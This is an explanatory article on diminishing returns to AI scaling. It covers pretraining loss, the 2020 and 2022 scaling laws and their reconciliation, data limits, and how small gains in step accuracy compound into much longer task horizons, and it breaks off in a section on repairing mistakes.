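# Diminishing Returns to AI Scaling, and Whether Small Gains Can Outpace Expectations

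## What does it mean to say that scaling has diminishing returns?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a vast body of text and can then write text, answer questions and carry out tasks. Since about 2020, developers have improved these models largely by scaling, which means building bigger models and training them on more data with more compute (arithmetic operations). Scaling has worked, but it has required steeply rising amounts of compute. OpenAI's GPT-3 was plainly better than GPT-2, and GPT-4 was plainly better than GPT-3. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute as the model before, as the research organisation Forethought points out in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025).

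In economics, an input has diminishing returns when each additional unit adds less output than the last. In AI, people use the phrase for at least three different claims, and someone can accept one while rejecting the others. Much of the argument over whether AI progress must slow, and over which companies can afford to keep scaling, comes from people switching between these claims.

### Where the compute goes

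Developers use compute at three stages, and pretraining has traditionally used the most. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make the correct token more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the field, pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips.

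In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts it toward the attempts that score well. Sometimes the score reflects which answers human judges prefer. For mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check of whether an answer is right or whether code runs. The machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) that pretraining gives a model knowledge and the later training lets the model access it.

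The third expense is inference compute, which the finished model uses each time it answers a question. Training, by contrast, is a one-time expense for each model. Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they reply, and longer chains use more compute.

Returns can shrink at each of these points, though not necessarily at the same rate. When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in 2024, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on competition mathematics, one against training compute and one against inference compute. Accuracy rose steadily on both, but as Forethought notes, the compute axes were logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplied the compute by the same factor. A straight line on such a chart means that each equal gain in accuracy requires a larger increase in compute than the last.

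### How loss is calculated

Developers judge pretraining by a single number, the loss, which they measure on text the model was not trained on. At each token, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. This value is zero when the probability is 1, and it grows as the probability falls. The loss is the average of these values over all the tokens.

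Raschka uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain the calculation. Here it is with invented probabilities for two models:

| Text so far | Next token | Model A: probability | Model A: surprise | Model B: probability | Model B: surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| I really | like | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.02 | 3.91 |
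| **Loss (average)** | | | **3.38** | | **3.14** |

Model B gives "chocolate" twice the probability that model A does, which makes its average loss 0.23 lower. A real test averages over far more text, so a small drop in loss reflects slightly better guesses in many places.

Some sources give perplexity instead, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so loss is the same as log-perplexity. Model A's perplexity is about 29, so on average it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 29 equally likely tokens. Loss also measures compression. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) shows that a token's surprise, calculated with a base-2 logarithm, is the smallest number of bits needed to store it for anyone who has the model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, accordingly describes pretraining as training a compressor and regards it as the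 main source of a model's intelligence.

Loss cannot fall to zero, because nobody could know for certain whether a sentence will end in "chocolate" or "music". Researchers call the loss above this unavoidable minimum the reducible loss. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts how the loss will fall as a developer adds compute, data or parameters.

Pretraining loss is a narrow measure of capability. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on the RL stage. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a measure of pretraining alone misses "at least half the picture". He adds that scores from different developers are hard to compare because their models divide text into tokens differently and learn from different data. OpenAI's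 GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but they scored 127 and 149 for general capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that difference to RL.

### Three claims under one name

The least controversial claim is that each extra unit of compute produces a smaller improvement than the last. The economist Scott Sumner gave an intuitive version in Econlib's *the importance of diminishing returns* in November 2024. He wrote that someone who had fully absorbed ten good economics textbooks would know a good deal, but after a hundred would probably not know even twice as much. The writer Gwern replied in the comments that nobody in the field should find this surprising, because "the returns have always diminished, right from the start." Developers had measured the decline in detail and used the resulting formulas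 to plan their models. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, concedes the point too in *Three Observations* (2025), which puts a model's intelligence at roughly the logarithm of the resources that go into it, so each tenfold increase in resources adds about the same amount of intelligence.

A much stronger claim is that progress has fallen below what the scaling laws predict. This was an open question when Sumner wrote. Bloomberg had just reported that an OpenAI model code-named Orion had fallen short of the company's hopes, and that two other leading developers were also getting less for their money than before. A short note on Gwern's website, *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, proposes using "diminishing returns" only in this stronger sense.

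Gwern's comment on Econlib also shows how hard it is to establish such a shortfall from outside. The new models might have predicted text less well than the formulas implied. They might have used only ten times GPT-4's compute rather than a hundred, in which case the formulas implied a modest gain. The loss might have fallen as predicted while scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) stayed flat, or benchmark scores might have risen without users noticing a difference. Only the first of these, a loss worse than predicted, would break a scaling law.

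A trend over time cannot settle the matter either. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. But its chart plots loss against dates, whereas a scaling law predicts loss from compute, so Raschka would like to see the same data plotted against training compute.

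The remaining claim is that each extra dollar spent on scaling buys less practical value. Altman denies this. In the same essay where he concedes that returns are logarithmic, he asserts that the economic value of steady gains in intelligence is "super-exponential" and concludes that there is no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. He gives no measurements to support this, and his company depends on such investment. Forethought is more cautious, treating it as a real possibility that quality rises slowly with spending while revenue rises quickly with quality.

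An example with invented figures shows how some of the three claims can be true while others are false. Suppose a developer's scaling law predicts that every tenfold increase in compute will cut the loss by a tenth, and the developer trains three models.

| Spending on compute | Predicted loss | Measured loss | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 3.00 | 3.00 | $2 million |
| $10 million | 2.70 | 2.70 | $20 million |
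| $100 million | 2.43 | 2.43 | $400 million |

Going from the $1 million model to the $10 million model costs an extra $9 million and lowers the loss by 0.30, or 0.033 per extra million. Going from the $10 million model to the $100 million model costs an extra $90 million and lowers the loss by 0.27, or 0.003 per extra million. Each extra unit of compute therefore reduces the loss by about one-eleventh as much as before. Yet every measured loss matches the scaling law's prediction, and practical value per dollar has even gone up. The extra spending on the $10 million model brought in $2 of revenue per dollar, while the extra spending on the $100 million model brought in about $4.20, perhaps because that model can finish whole jobs where the others could only help.

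If the largest model earned $50 million instead, and nothing else in the table changed, the last $90 million of spending would bring in 33 cents per dollar and look like a mistake. The loss figures would be the same in both cases, so an investor couldn't tell from loss data alone which case is real.

### Measures that reach beyond raw compute

Raw compute understates developers' resources because their methods also improve. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying training compute by the efficiency gained from better methods and data. Forethought, citing estimates by the research group Epoch AI, says compute grew about fourfold a year and efficiency about threefold, so effective compute grew about twelvefold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that raw compute grew by a factor of ten million in ten years, while better methods contributed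 a further factor of more than 10,000.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the same progress in two ways: each year, a given level of ability needs less compute, and a given amount of compute yields more ability. Forethought warns that if a developer had to multiply its compute to get the next gain before a better method came along, it still has to afterwards, though it starts from less compute. However, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that most of the methods it tested give small compute savings that do not vary with scale, and that these explain only about a tenth of the total improvement. Some of the important advances help more in large training runs, so a small developer may not get their full benefit.

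Two common measures of ability itself are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the time horizon. The ECI combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI put GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro at about 159 in March 2026. The time horizon, from the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task that a model completes in 50% of attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do it.

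### What people conclude from shrinking returns

Some observers expect rising costs to leave only governments and large corporations able to train and use the leading models. If every visible improvement takes a multiple of the compute used for the last one, budgets have to multiply too, and fewer organisations can keep paying. Gwern made a version of this argument about Chinese developers in the Econlib comments, saying that one or two keen research groups can reproduce a model that needed 128 chips, but that catching up with one that needed a million may be a great deal harder. The argument assumes that a model somewhat behind the best is worth much less than the best. If that is wrong, a weaker developer could still earn enough from such a model to stay in business.

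One argument against expecting a slowdown is that small gains have outsized effects. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that valuable work tends to consist of many steps, any one of which can spoil the result. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing about 69 in a row, or about 138 if it gets 99.5% right. The length of task it can manage doubles, although its accuracy on single steps rises by only half a percentage point. This calculation assumes that every step is equally risky and that the model never corrects an error, but Sinha and colleagues found in their own experiments that accuracy falls as a task goes on. Still, some users report a similar effect in practice. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 were only incrementally better than earlier models, yet crossed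 an "invisible capability line" beyond which many harder coding problems became solvable.

These two arguments lead to different conclusions about the pace of progress, but they may well lead to the same conclusion about which developers can keep competing, because if half a point of accuracy doubles the work a model can do, the developer that can afford the half point gains a great deal. Forethought observes that if revenue grew faster than spending, the result would be a market of a few companies, each investing all it can.

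A third position, argued in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025), is that diminishing returns help weaker developers catch up. Better chips and methods raise every developer's effective compute, even if its budget never grows. The leader also multiplies its spending every year, but the resulting advantage in loss eventually shrinks. In the paper's model, the gap between the leader and a developer with a fixed budget of $1,000 widens at first, then closes.

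A closing gap in loss does not necessarily mean a closing gap in anything people care about. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the earlier paper, describes two hypothetical software engineers who use AI to write code. One has to check the work every few hours and wants each stretch to be correct. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a cheap model will eventually serve this engineer about as well as an expensive one. The other wants to hand over the longest task a model can complete with a tolerable risk of error. Task length has no such ceiling, and this engineer will keep seeing a difference between the two models.

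## How quickly do returns shrink under the known scaling laws?

How quickly returns shrink depends mostly on the scaling exponent, which sets how fast loss falls as compute grows. People still base their arguments on the exponents from two papers, one led by researchers at OpenAI in 2020 and the other by researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in 2022. The papers gave conflicting advice about how to use a compute budget, and researchers took several years to work out why.

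### The laws of 2020 and 2022

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports the loss of models trained with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. Loss followed a power law, meaning that multiplying the compute by a fixed factor always multiplied the loss by a fixed factor. The exponent for compute was 0.050, so ten times the compute multiplied the loss by 10^(-0.050), or about 0.89. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied it by 0.95. The paper reports no sign of the trend flattening, but notes that it would have to flatten before the loss reached zero.

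"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) also describes how to divide a compute budget between model size and training text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so C ≈ 6ND, where C is the compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For a fixed C, a bigger model means less text. According to the 2020 law, the best N grows as C^0.73 and the best D only as C^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should use a model about 5.5 times bigger and 1.8 times as much text. Developers accordingly built bigger models, and most of the largest ones were trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

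Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer after training more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best split in three ways: training models of fixed sizes on varying amounts of text, varying model size under fixed compute budgets, and fitting one formula to all the results. Each method indicated that size and data should grow about equally, each roughly as C^0.5. This became a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter.

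To test it, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. The fitted formula shows where the gain came from:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The 1.69 is the floor that no model could get below. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited training data. Putting three models into the formula gives these rounded figures:

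| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 0.17 | 0.08 | 1.95 |

Gopher was already so large that extra parameters could gain it very little, while more text could gain it a lot.

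The last row, Meta's LLaMA-3 8B, was trained on about 1,875 tokens per parameter, far above the 20-to-1 rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that this rule is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. It ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. By the formula, a model that followed the rule could have reached LLaMA-3 8B's loss with roughly half the training compute, but it would have been several times larger and so more expensive to run. The formula describes DeepMind's text, so it can only roughly compare models trained on other text. In the Econlib comments, Gwern gives this shift toward small models and more text much of the credit for the fall in AI prices, and guesses that if the 2020 advice had held, the difference in cost would often have been something like tenfold.

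### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, which helps reduce the loss. The 2020 team used one long schedule for every model and took the loss partway through as an estimate of what a shorter run would achieve. The learning rate is still high at that point, so these estimates of the loss were too high and made short runs on less text look worse than they were.

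*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the 2020 law on two text datasets and traced its disagreement with the 2022 law to three other causes. The 2020 work left out the compute used by a model's last layer, used a warmup (the opening phase in which the learning rate rises) that was too long for small runs, and did not adjust the training settings to the size of the model. Correcting these problems produced excellent agreement with the 2022 law, and careful lowering of the learning rate was not essential to it. Better settings lowered the loss a good deal in small runs but only slightly in large ones, so a trend line drawn mainly through small runs had the wrong slope.

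A related explanation is that the two teams counted parameters differently, and *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes much of the gap to this. The 2020 team left out embeddings, the parameters that turn each token into a list of numbers. Embeddings barely change the count in a large model, but in a small one they can outnumber all the other parameters. The AI researcher Weng (2026) includes this explanation in a review of the history, *Scaling Laws, Carefully*.

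With the 2020 team's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a small model with 4 layers and a width of 256 has about 3 million parameters by their count, which excludes embeddings, and 13 million more in its embeddings. A model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 has about 1.5 billion by the same count and only 80 million in embeddings. From the smaller model to the larger, the total grows about 97-fold, but the 2020 count grows about 470-fold. If the best amount of text grows in proportion to the total, it also grows 97-fold, and anyone using the 2020 count would conclude that model size should grow much faster than data.

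The 2022 paper also had a mistake. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed part of its data and found that the published formula did not fit the points well. A Chinese news report from July 2026, 新智元's *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*, explains that the fitting program averaged the errors instead of adding them up, which made it stop too early. For a model with a trillion parameters, the faulty formula implied 94 trillion tokens of text, while the method based on fixed compute budgets implied about 27 trillion. Correcting the mistake brought the formula into line with the other two methods, which strengthened the case for the 20-to-1 rule, although the exact coefficients are less certain.

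### What each tenfold increase buys

If a developer always chooses the best size and amount of text, the 2022 formula reduces to a curve in compute alone. With rounded coefficients, it is

L = 1070·C^(-0.155) + 1.7

Gundlach and colleagues use the same curve in their model of weaker developers catching up. It gives the following losses:

| Training compute (operations) | Predicted loss | Reducible loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
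|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 1.99 | 0.29 | |
| 10^24 | 1.90 | 0.20 | 0.087 |
| 10^25 | 1.84 | 0.14 | 0.061 |
| 10^26 | 1.80 | 0.10 | 0.043 |

Each tenfold increase in compute yields about 70% of the previous increase's gain, because 10^(-0.155) is about 0.70. It also requires ten times as many extra operations, so the gain per extra operation is only about 7% of what it was one step earlier.

If k is the multiple of compute needed to halve the reducible loss, then k^(-0.155) = 1/2, so k = 2^(1/0.155), or about 90. On this curve, each 70-fold step between OpenAI's GPT generations would have removed about 48% of the reducible loss, if OpenAI had split its compute in the best way. With an exponent of 0.05, halving the reducible loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

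The gap between 90 and a million makes the two laws look more different than they are. The 2020 law has no floor, so its exponent applies to the whole loss, while the 2022 curve's exponent of 0.155 applies only to the part above the floor. Around 10^20 operations, close to the largest runs of the 2020 study, both predict that ten times the compute cuts the whole loss by about 11%. From 10^25 to 10^26, the 2020 law still predicts an 11% cut, but the 2022 curve predicts only 2.3%, because most of the remaining loss is the floor.

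An exponent near 0.155 has some theoretical support. Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* starts from the idea that a model has to store many more features of language than its width allows. The features interfere with one another, which adds a loss inversely proportional to the width. If depth grows along with width, the number of parameters, N, grows as the cube of the width, so this loss falls as N^(-1/3), close to the 0.34 in the 2022 formula. If N also grows as the square root of compute, C, the loss falls as C^(-1/6). Liu finds that this agrees with measurements on real models. With an exponent of one-sixth, halving the reducible loss takes 64 times the compute, so even a small change in the exponent matters to a budget.

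*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) points out that the clear relationship holds for loss on one fixed distribution of text. A developer who changes the text or how it is divided into tokens needs a new fit, and the 1.7 may change along with the other fitted values. The curve therefore should not be read as a forecast for any particular company's model.

### The scaling paradox

In an essay published by Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord finds it paradoxical that the laws that inspired the AI boom describe very poor returns. Ord defines a model's accuracy as one divided by its loss. Under the 2020 law, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the parameters as about the 13th, and the data as about the 11th. Computer scientists rarely see powers above 3 in problems they regard as practical to solve. Ord adds that the charts in the 2020 paper make the poor returns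 hard to see because their axes are logarithmic and use different scales. In one chart, the loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute rises a millionfold.

The arithmetic is right, but the 20th power depends on measuring improvement by loss. A loss of 6 is a perplexity of about 403, and a loss of 3 is a perplexity of about 20. Measured by perplexity, the same millionfold increase brings a 20-fold improvement, which sounds much better, though neither loss nor perplexity measures how useful the model is.

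Ord thinks returns look worse under the 2022 law because its curve flattens where a pure power law would keep falling. That is true of the total loss, which can never drop below 1.7, however much compute is used. But the compute needed to cut the reducible loss by a given factor grows as roughly the 6.5th power of that factor, which is steep but much less so than the 20th power.

Ord thinks the scaling laws excited people despite their inefficiency because AI companies started with small budgets. They could spend thousands of times more than on any earlier experiment and still stay within what a large company could fund. If the result could do more than half of all human work, it might be worth the price. Ord also takes the inefficiency as a hint that better methods exist, since people become intelligent without reading the entire internet.

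Two months earlier, Gwern had answered on Econlib that only a shortfall from the predicted curve would be news. Gwern also compared AI to computing in general, arguing that the moon landings used less computation than a browser now uses to animate a tab icon, yet computers matter far more today. The comparison shows that a technology can become more important while its returns per operation fall, but not that AI will.

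Ord and Gwern do not disagree about the curves. Ord is concerned with how much compute each gain takes, and Gwern with whether the gains arrive as predicted. In the worked example, the predicted loss at 10^26 operations is 1.80. If a developer measured 1.84 instead, the run would have achieved only what the scaling law predicts for a tenth of the compute. Even a loss only 0.01 above the prediction would be equivalent to wasting nearly half the compute. As the curve flattens, a developer therefore needs increasingly precise measurements to tell whether a disappointing model has fallen short of the law's prediction.

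### From loss to benchmark scores

Few users care about loss, so developers also want to predict scores on benchmarks. The usual method has two stages: predict the loss from the compute, then predict the score from the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that errors in the first stage compound in the second. Working at Apple, they propose predicting the score directly from compute:

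-log(Q) = A/C^α

Here Q is the fraction of questions the model answers correctly, and A and α are numbers fitted separately for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, the score is first rescaled so that random guessing scores zero. With four options, a raw score of 40% becomes 20%.

The formula produces an S-shaped curve. Suppose that on some benchmark every tenfold increase in compute halves -log(Q), which corresponds to an α of about 0.30:

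| Compute, as a multiple of the first model's | Accuracy | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | |
| 10 | 10.0% | 9.0 |
| 100 | 31.6% | 21.6 |
| 1,000 | 56.2% | 24.6 |
| 10,000 | 75.0% | 18.8 |
| 100,000 | 86.6% | 11.6 |

For the first few steps, each tenfold increase gains more points than the one before. After that the gains shrink, because accuracy can't go above 100%. The rule is the same in every row, but someone who saw only part of the table could conclude that progress was accelerating (from the first three rows) or that it had stalled (from the last three). A benchmark made of long tasks would add another bend to the curve, since small errors compound over many steps.

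Krajewski and colleagues tested the formula in 130 experiments on twelve benchmarks, with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted it to the smaller runs and predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were off by about 2 percentage points on average, and the largest error was 5.6 points, on a set of school mathematics problems. These predictions are good, but 6.7 times is much less than the 70-fold jump between GPT generations. They excluded from the fit any result less than 5 points above guessing because such scores were too noisy, so the formula is least tested at the point where a model first begins to solve a kind of problem.

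Other researchers have found scores harder to predict. Lourie, Hu and Cho looked at 46 tasks and found dependable scaling in only 39% of them. In the others, scores varied erratically, rose and then fell, or got worse with scale. *Can Humans Reliably Detect Scaling Laws* questions that figure, because it depends on someone deciding which plots look predictable, and reasonable observers may disagree. The finding still suggests that the smooth curves on Apple's twelve benchmarks may not carry over to every task.

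### When text runs short

All of these curves assume a developer can always get more text. Under the 2022 law, the amount needed grows about 3.2-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10^26 operations needs about 18 trillion tokens, and one of 10^28 needs about 180 trillion.

If the supply of text stops growing, the formula gives a higher floor on the loss. For a developer who has 5 trillion tokens and uses each of them once, the data term stays at 0.11, so no model of any size can get the loss below about 1.80. A developer with unlimited text would reach that loss at around 10^26 operations and could lower it further with more compute.

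Commentators disagree about how soon a shortage of text will matter. A forum comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, cites a projection that models in 2031 will use 200 to 400 times the compute of those now deployed. Under the 2022 law, they would need 14 to 20 times as much text. According to the comment, the supply is plausibly in some trouble already at 2026 levels of compute, though running out of data would not make the scaling law false. Gwern was less worried in the Econlib discussion, noting that developers had reported training on a few million books, while Google Books holds closer to a few hundred million. Developers could also license archives, pay people to write, or use models to produce and filter text.

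The other option is to use the same text several times. The 2022 formula can't describe this, because it treats a repeated token as if it were new, and Hoffmann and colleagues limited their conclusions to a single pass through the data. The lecture notes *Scaling Laws* summarise work by Muennighoff and colleagues in which repeating text helped, but with predictably declining returns. A large model trained on the same text too many times also begins to overfit, memorising that text and getting worse at predicting anything else.

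Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, extend the formula to cover this. They keep the floor, the size term and the data term, but count every pass through the text in the data term. They add a penalty for overfitting, which grows with the number of passes and the size of the model and shrinks as the amount of distinct text grows. They also subtract a term for ensembling, in which a developer trains several models and combines their predictions. With one pass and one model, both new terms are zero and the formula has the same form as the 2022 law.

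In their experiments, loss on a fixed body of text kept falling as compute grew, provided that they also changed the training settings. The most important change was much stronger weight decay for bigger models, which constantly pulls the parameters toward zero and discourages memorising. With earlier settings, the extra compute made the loss worse. The best model size also kept growing with compute. For 5 trillion tokens, the 20-to-1 rule limits the model to 250 billion parameters, but under the new law the best total at 10^29 operations is about 7,000 times as many, spread over the whole ensemble.

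That last figure is a long extrapolation. Vegesna and colleagues report that their rule for the training settings stayed close to the best at 16 times the compute used to fit it, but 10^29 operations is a thousand times the largest budget in the worked example. If the result holds at that scale, a shortage of text would make each further gain more expensive but would not end the gains. The difficulty would shift from finding text to paying for compute.

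## How can a small gain in accuracy become a large gain in ability?

Sinha and colleagues use a simple formula to argue that raising accuracy on single steps by half a percentage point can double the length of task a model completes. Real models break the formula's assumptions, sometimes to their benefit and sometimes not.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose that a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, that the steps are independent of one another, and that the model never repairs a mistake. The probability of getting H steps right in a row is then p^H. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate, s, and taking logarithms gives the horizon length, the number of steps the model can complete at that success rate:

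H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% lengthens the task it can complete half the time from about 69 steps to about 693.

When p is close to 1, the formula simplifies to H ≈ 0.69/(1 − p), where 1 − p is the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon length. The same gain in accuracy therefore adds more steps when accuracy is already high. An extra tenth of a percentage point adds less than a tenth of a step at 90% accuracy, about 8 steps at 99%, and about 350 at 99.8%.

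The same progress can therefore look slow or fast depending on which measure is plotted. For the horizon length to double from 1 step to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, step accuracy has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%. Someone who plotted only accuracy would see the gains shrink from 21 points to 2 and might conclude that the developer was running out of ideas, even though the horizon length doubled each time.

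Users who need better than even odds of success must limit the same model to much shorter tasks. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has an even chance of finishing a task of 693 steps, but a 99% chance only if the task has 10 steps or fewer. Halving the error rate roughly doubles both lengths.

### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues wanted a task that required no planning and no outside knowledge, so that a model could fail only in carrying it out. They gave each model a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn, they named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and reply with the new total, without writing out any reasoning. They tested two families of open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3 (4 to 32 billion parameters) and Google's Gemma 3 (4 to 27 billion).

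All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. Accuracy then fell quickly, but larger models lasted many more turns. This is striking because every model had the same dictionary and instructions, and almost all of them could do a single step. The gains from size did not seem to shrink, but Sinha and colleagues declined to fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes in each family. They also compared models by size rather than by training compute, so we can't tell from their results how much more compute a model needs to last twice as many turns.

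The formula assumes that step accuracy stays constant, but Qwen3-32B, the best model tested, must have become less accurate as it went on. Its first answers were almost always right, and a model that kept a step accuracy of 99% would keep its task accuracy above 50% for 68 turns. Qwen3-32B's task accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns, which corresponds to an average step accuracy of no more than about 95.5%.

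Models may lose accuracy over a long conversation because they have trouble using so much text, or because their earlier mistakes stay in view and lead to new ones. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, larger models held up better, and some with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. But the more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models became, including the larger ones. They call this effect self-conditioning. They suspect it comes from pretraining, which teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a column of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total.

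Written reasoning removed the effect in Qwen3 models, which were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. RL may have trained them to produce correct results instead of likely continuations. The setup also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped them start each turn afresh. Telling models to check their previous total was much less effective, partly because they made mistakes while checking.

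Reasoning also lets models do more within a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words that a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could not exceed six words. With written reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 2,176, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Newer models have superseded all of these, but the gap between the top two still illustrates the formula well. If every step had the same chance of error, GPT-5's result would imply a step accuracy of 99.990% and Claude 4 Sonnet's 99.948%. That difference of 0.04 percentage points is too small for an ordinary benchmark to detect, but it corresponds to a fivefold difference in task length.

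### How much compute does a doubling cost?

Fogelson and colleagues connect the horizon length to the scaling laws. If L is the reducible loss, a model picks the right token with a probability of roughly e^(-L), so it gets a passage of T tokens right with a probability of roughly e^(-LT). When LT is small, the error rate is approximately LT, so it falls in proportion to the reducible loss. Each doubling of the horizon length requires halving the error rate, and therefore the reducible loss, which takes about 90 times as much compute under the 2022 law.

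Here is what that implies for a model that starts with a step accuracy of 99%:

| Compute, as a multiple of the first model's | Step accuracy | Gain in percentage points | Horizon length at 50% | Gain in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | | 69 | |
| 90 | 99.5% | 0.5 | 139 | 70 |
| 8,100 | 99.75% | 0.25 | 277 | 138 |
| 729,000 | 99.875% | 0.125 | 555 | 278 |

Each row gains half as much accuracy as the one before but about twice as many steps. Returns per unit of compute still diminish. The first 70 extra steps take 89 units of compute and the next 138 take 8,010, so each unit adds about a 45th as many steps as before. But because of compounding, when compute grows exponentially, the horizon length keeps growing by the same factor for every 90-fold increase in compute.

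None of these papers gives the speed of that growth, but it can be estimated from their figures. Gundlach and colleagues give annual growth rates of 3.57-fold for spending, 1.4-fold for hardware efficiency and 2.8-fold for methods and data, which together raise effective compute about 14-fold a year. At that rate, a 90-fold increase takes ln(90)/ln(14) years, or about 20 months. METR found that the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Over six years, the horizon would grow about 12-fold if it doubled every 20 months, compared with more than 1,200-fold if it doubled every seven.

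The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- Step errors fall in strict proportion to reducible loss.
- Steps are independent, and models never repair their mistakes.
- The exponent from 2022 still describes current models.
- Better methods and data lower the loss as much as the equivalent amount of extra compute would.
- A step takes a skilled person a fixed amount of time, so that a count of steps can stand in for METR's hours.

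The link between loss and errors is probably the weakest of these. At 10^26 operations, the 2022 law predicts a reducible loss of about 0.10. If all of that loss counted as errors, a model would have only a 37% chance of completing a ten-token step, and real models do far better. Presumably much of the remaining loss comes from choices of wording that don't affect whether a step succeeds. The errors that do matter might fall faster or more slowly than the loss as a whole.

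Still, the gap between 20 months and seven is too wide to close by adjusting the growth rate, since effective compute would have to grow more than 2,000-fold a year. On this simple account, compounding pretraining gains alone cannot explain the trend. Either models are improving in ways that pretraining loss does not capture, or lower loss helps with long tasks more than the account assumes.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose developers had used much the same methods for every size. They found some evidence that the time horizon grows as roughly the 0.454th power of training compute. Doubling the time horizon would then take only 4.6 times as much compute. If compute grows 14-fold a year, the time horizon would double about every seven months, which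 matches METR's trend.

The match is close, but the data are limited. Whitfill and colleagues had only two model families, inferred many of the time horizons from benchmark scores, and measured the Llama models less carefully than METR normally would. The slope also flattened somewhat for the largest models. If the figure is right, the time horizon grows as about the cube of what the simple account predicts, so bigger models must gain something besides a proportionally lower error rate.

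### Repairing mistakes

The ability to repair mistakes may be part of what they gain. Suppose a model notices and fixes a share r of its errors before they do any damage. Only the rest can spoil the task, so the horizon length becomes

H ≈ 0.69 / ((1 − p)(1 − r))

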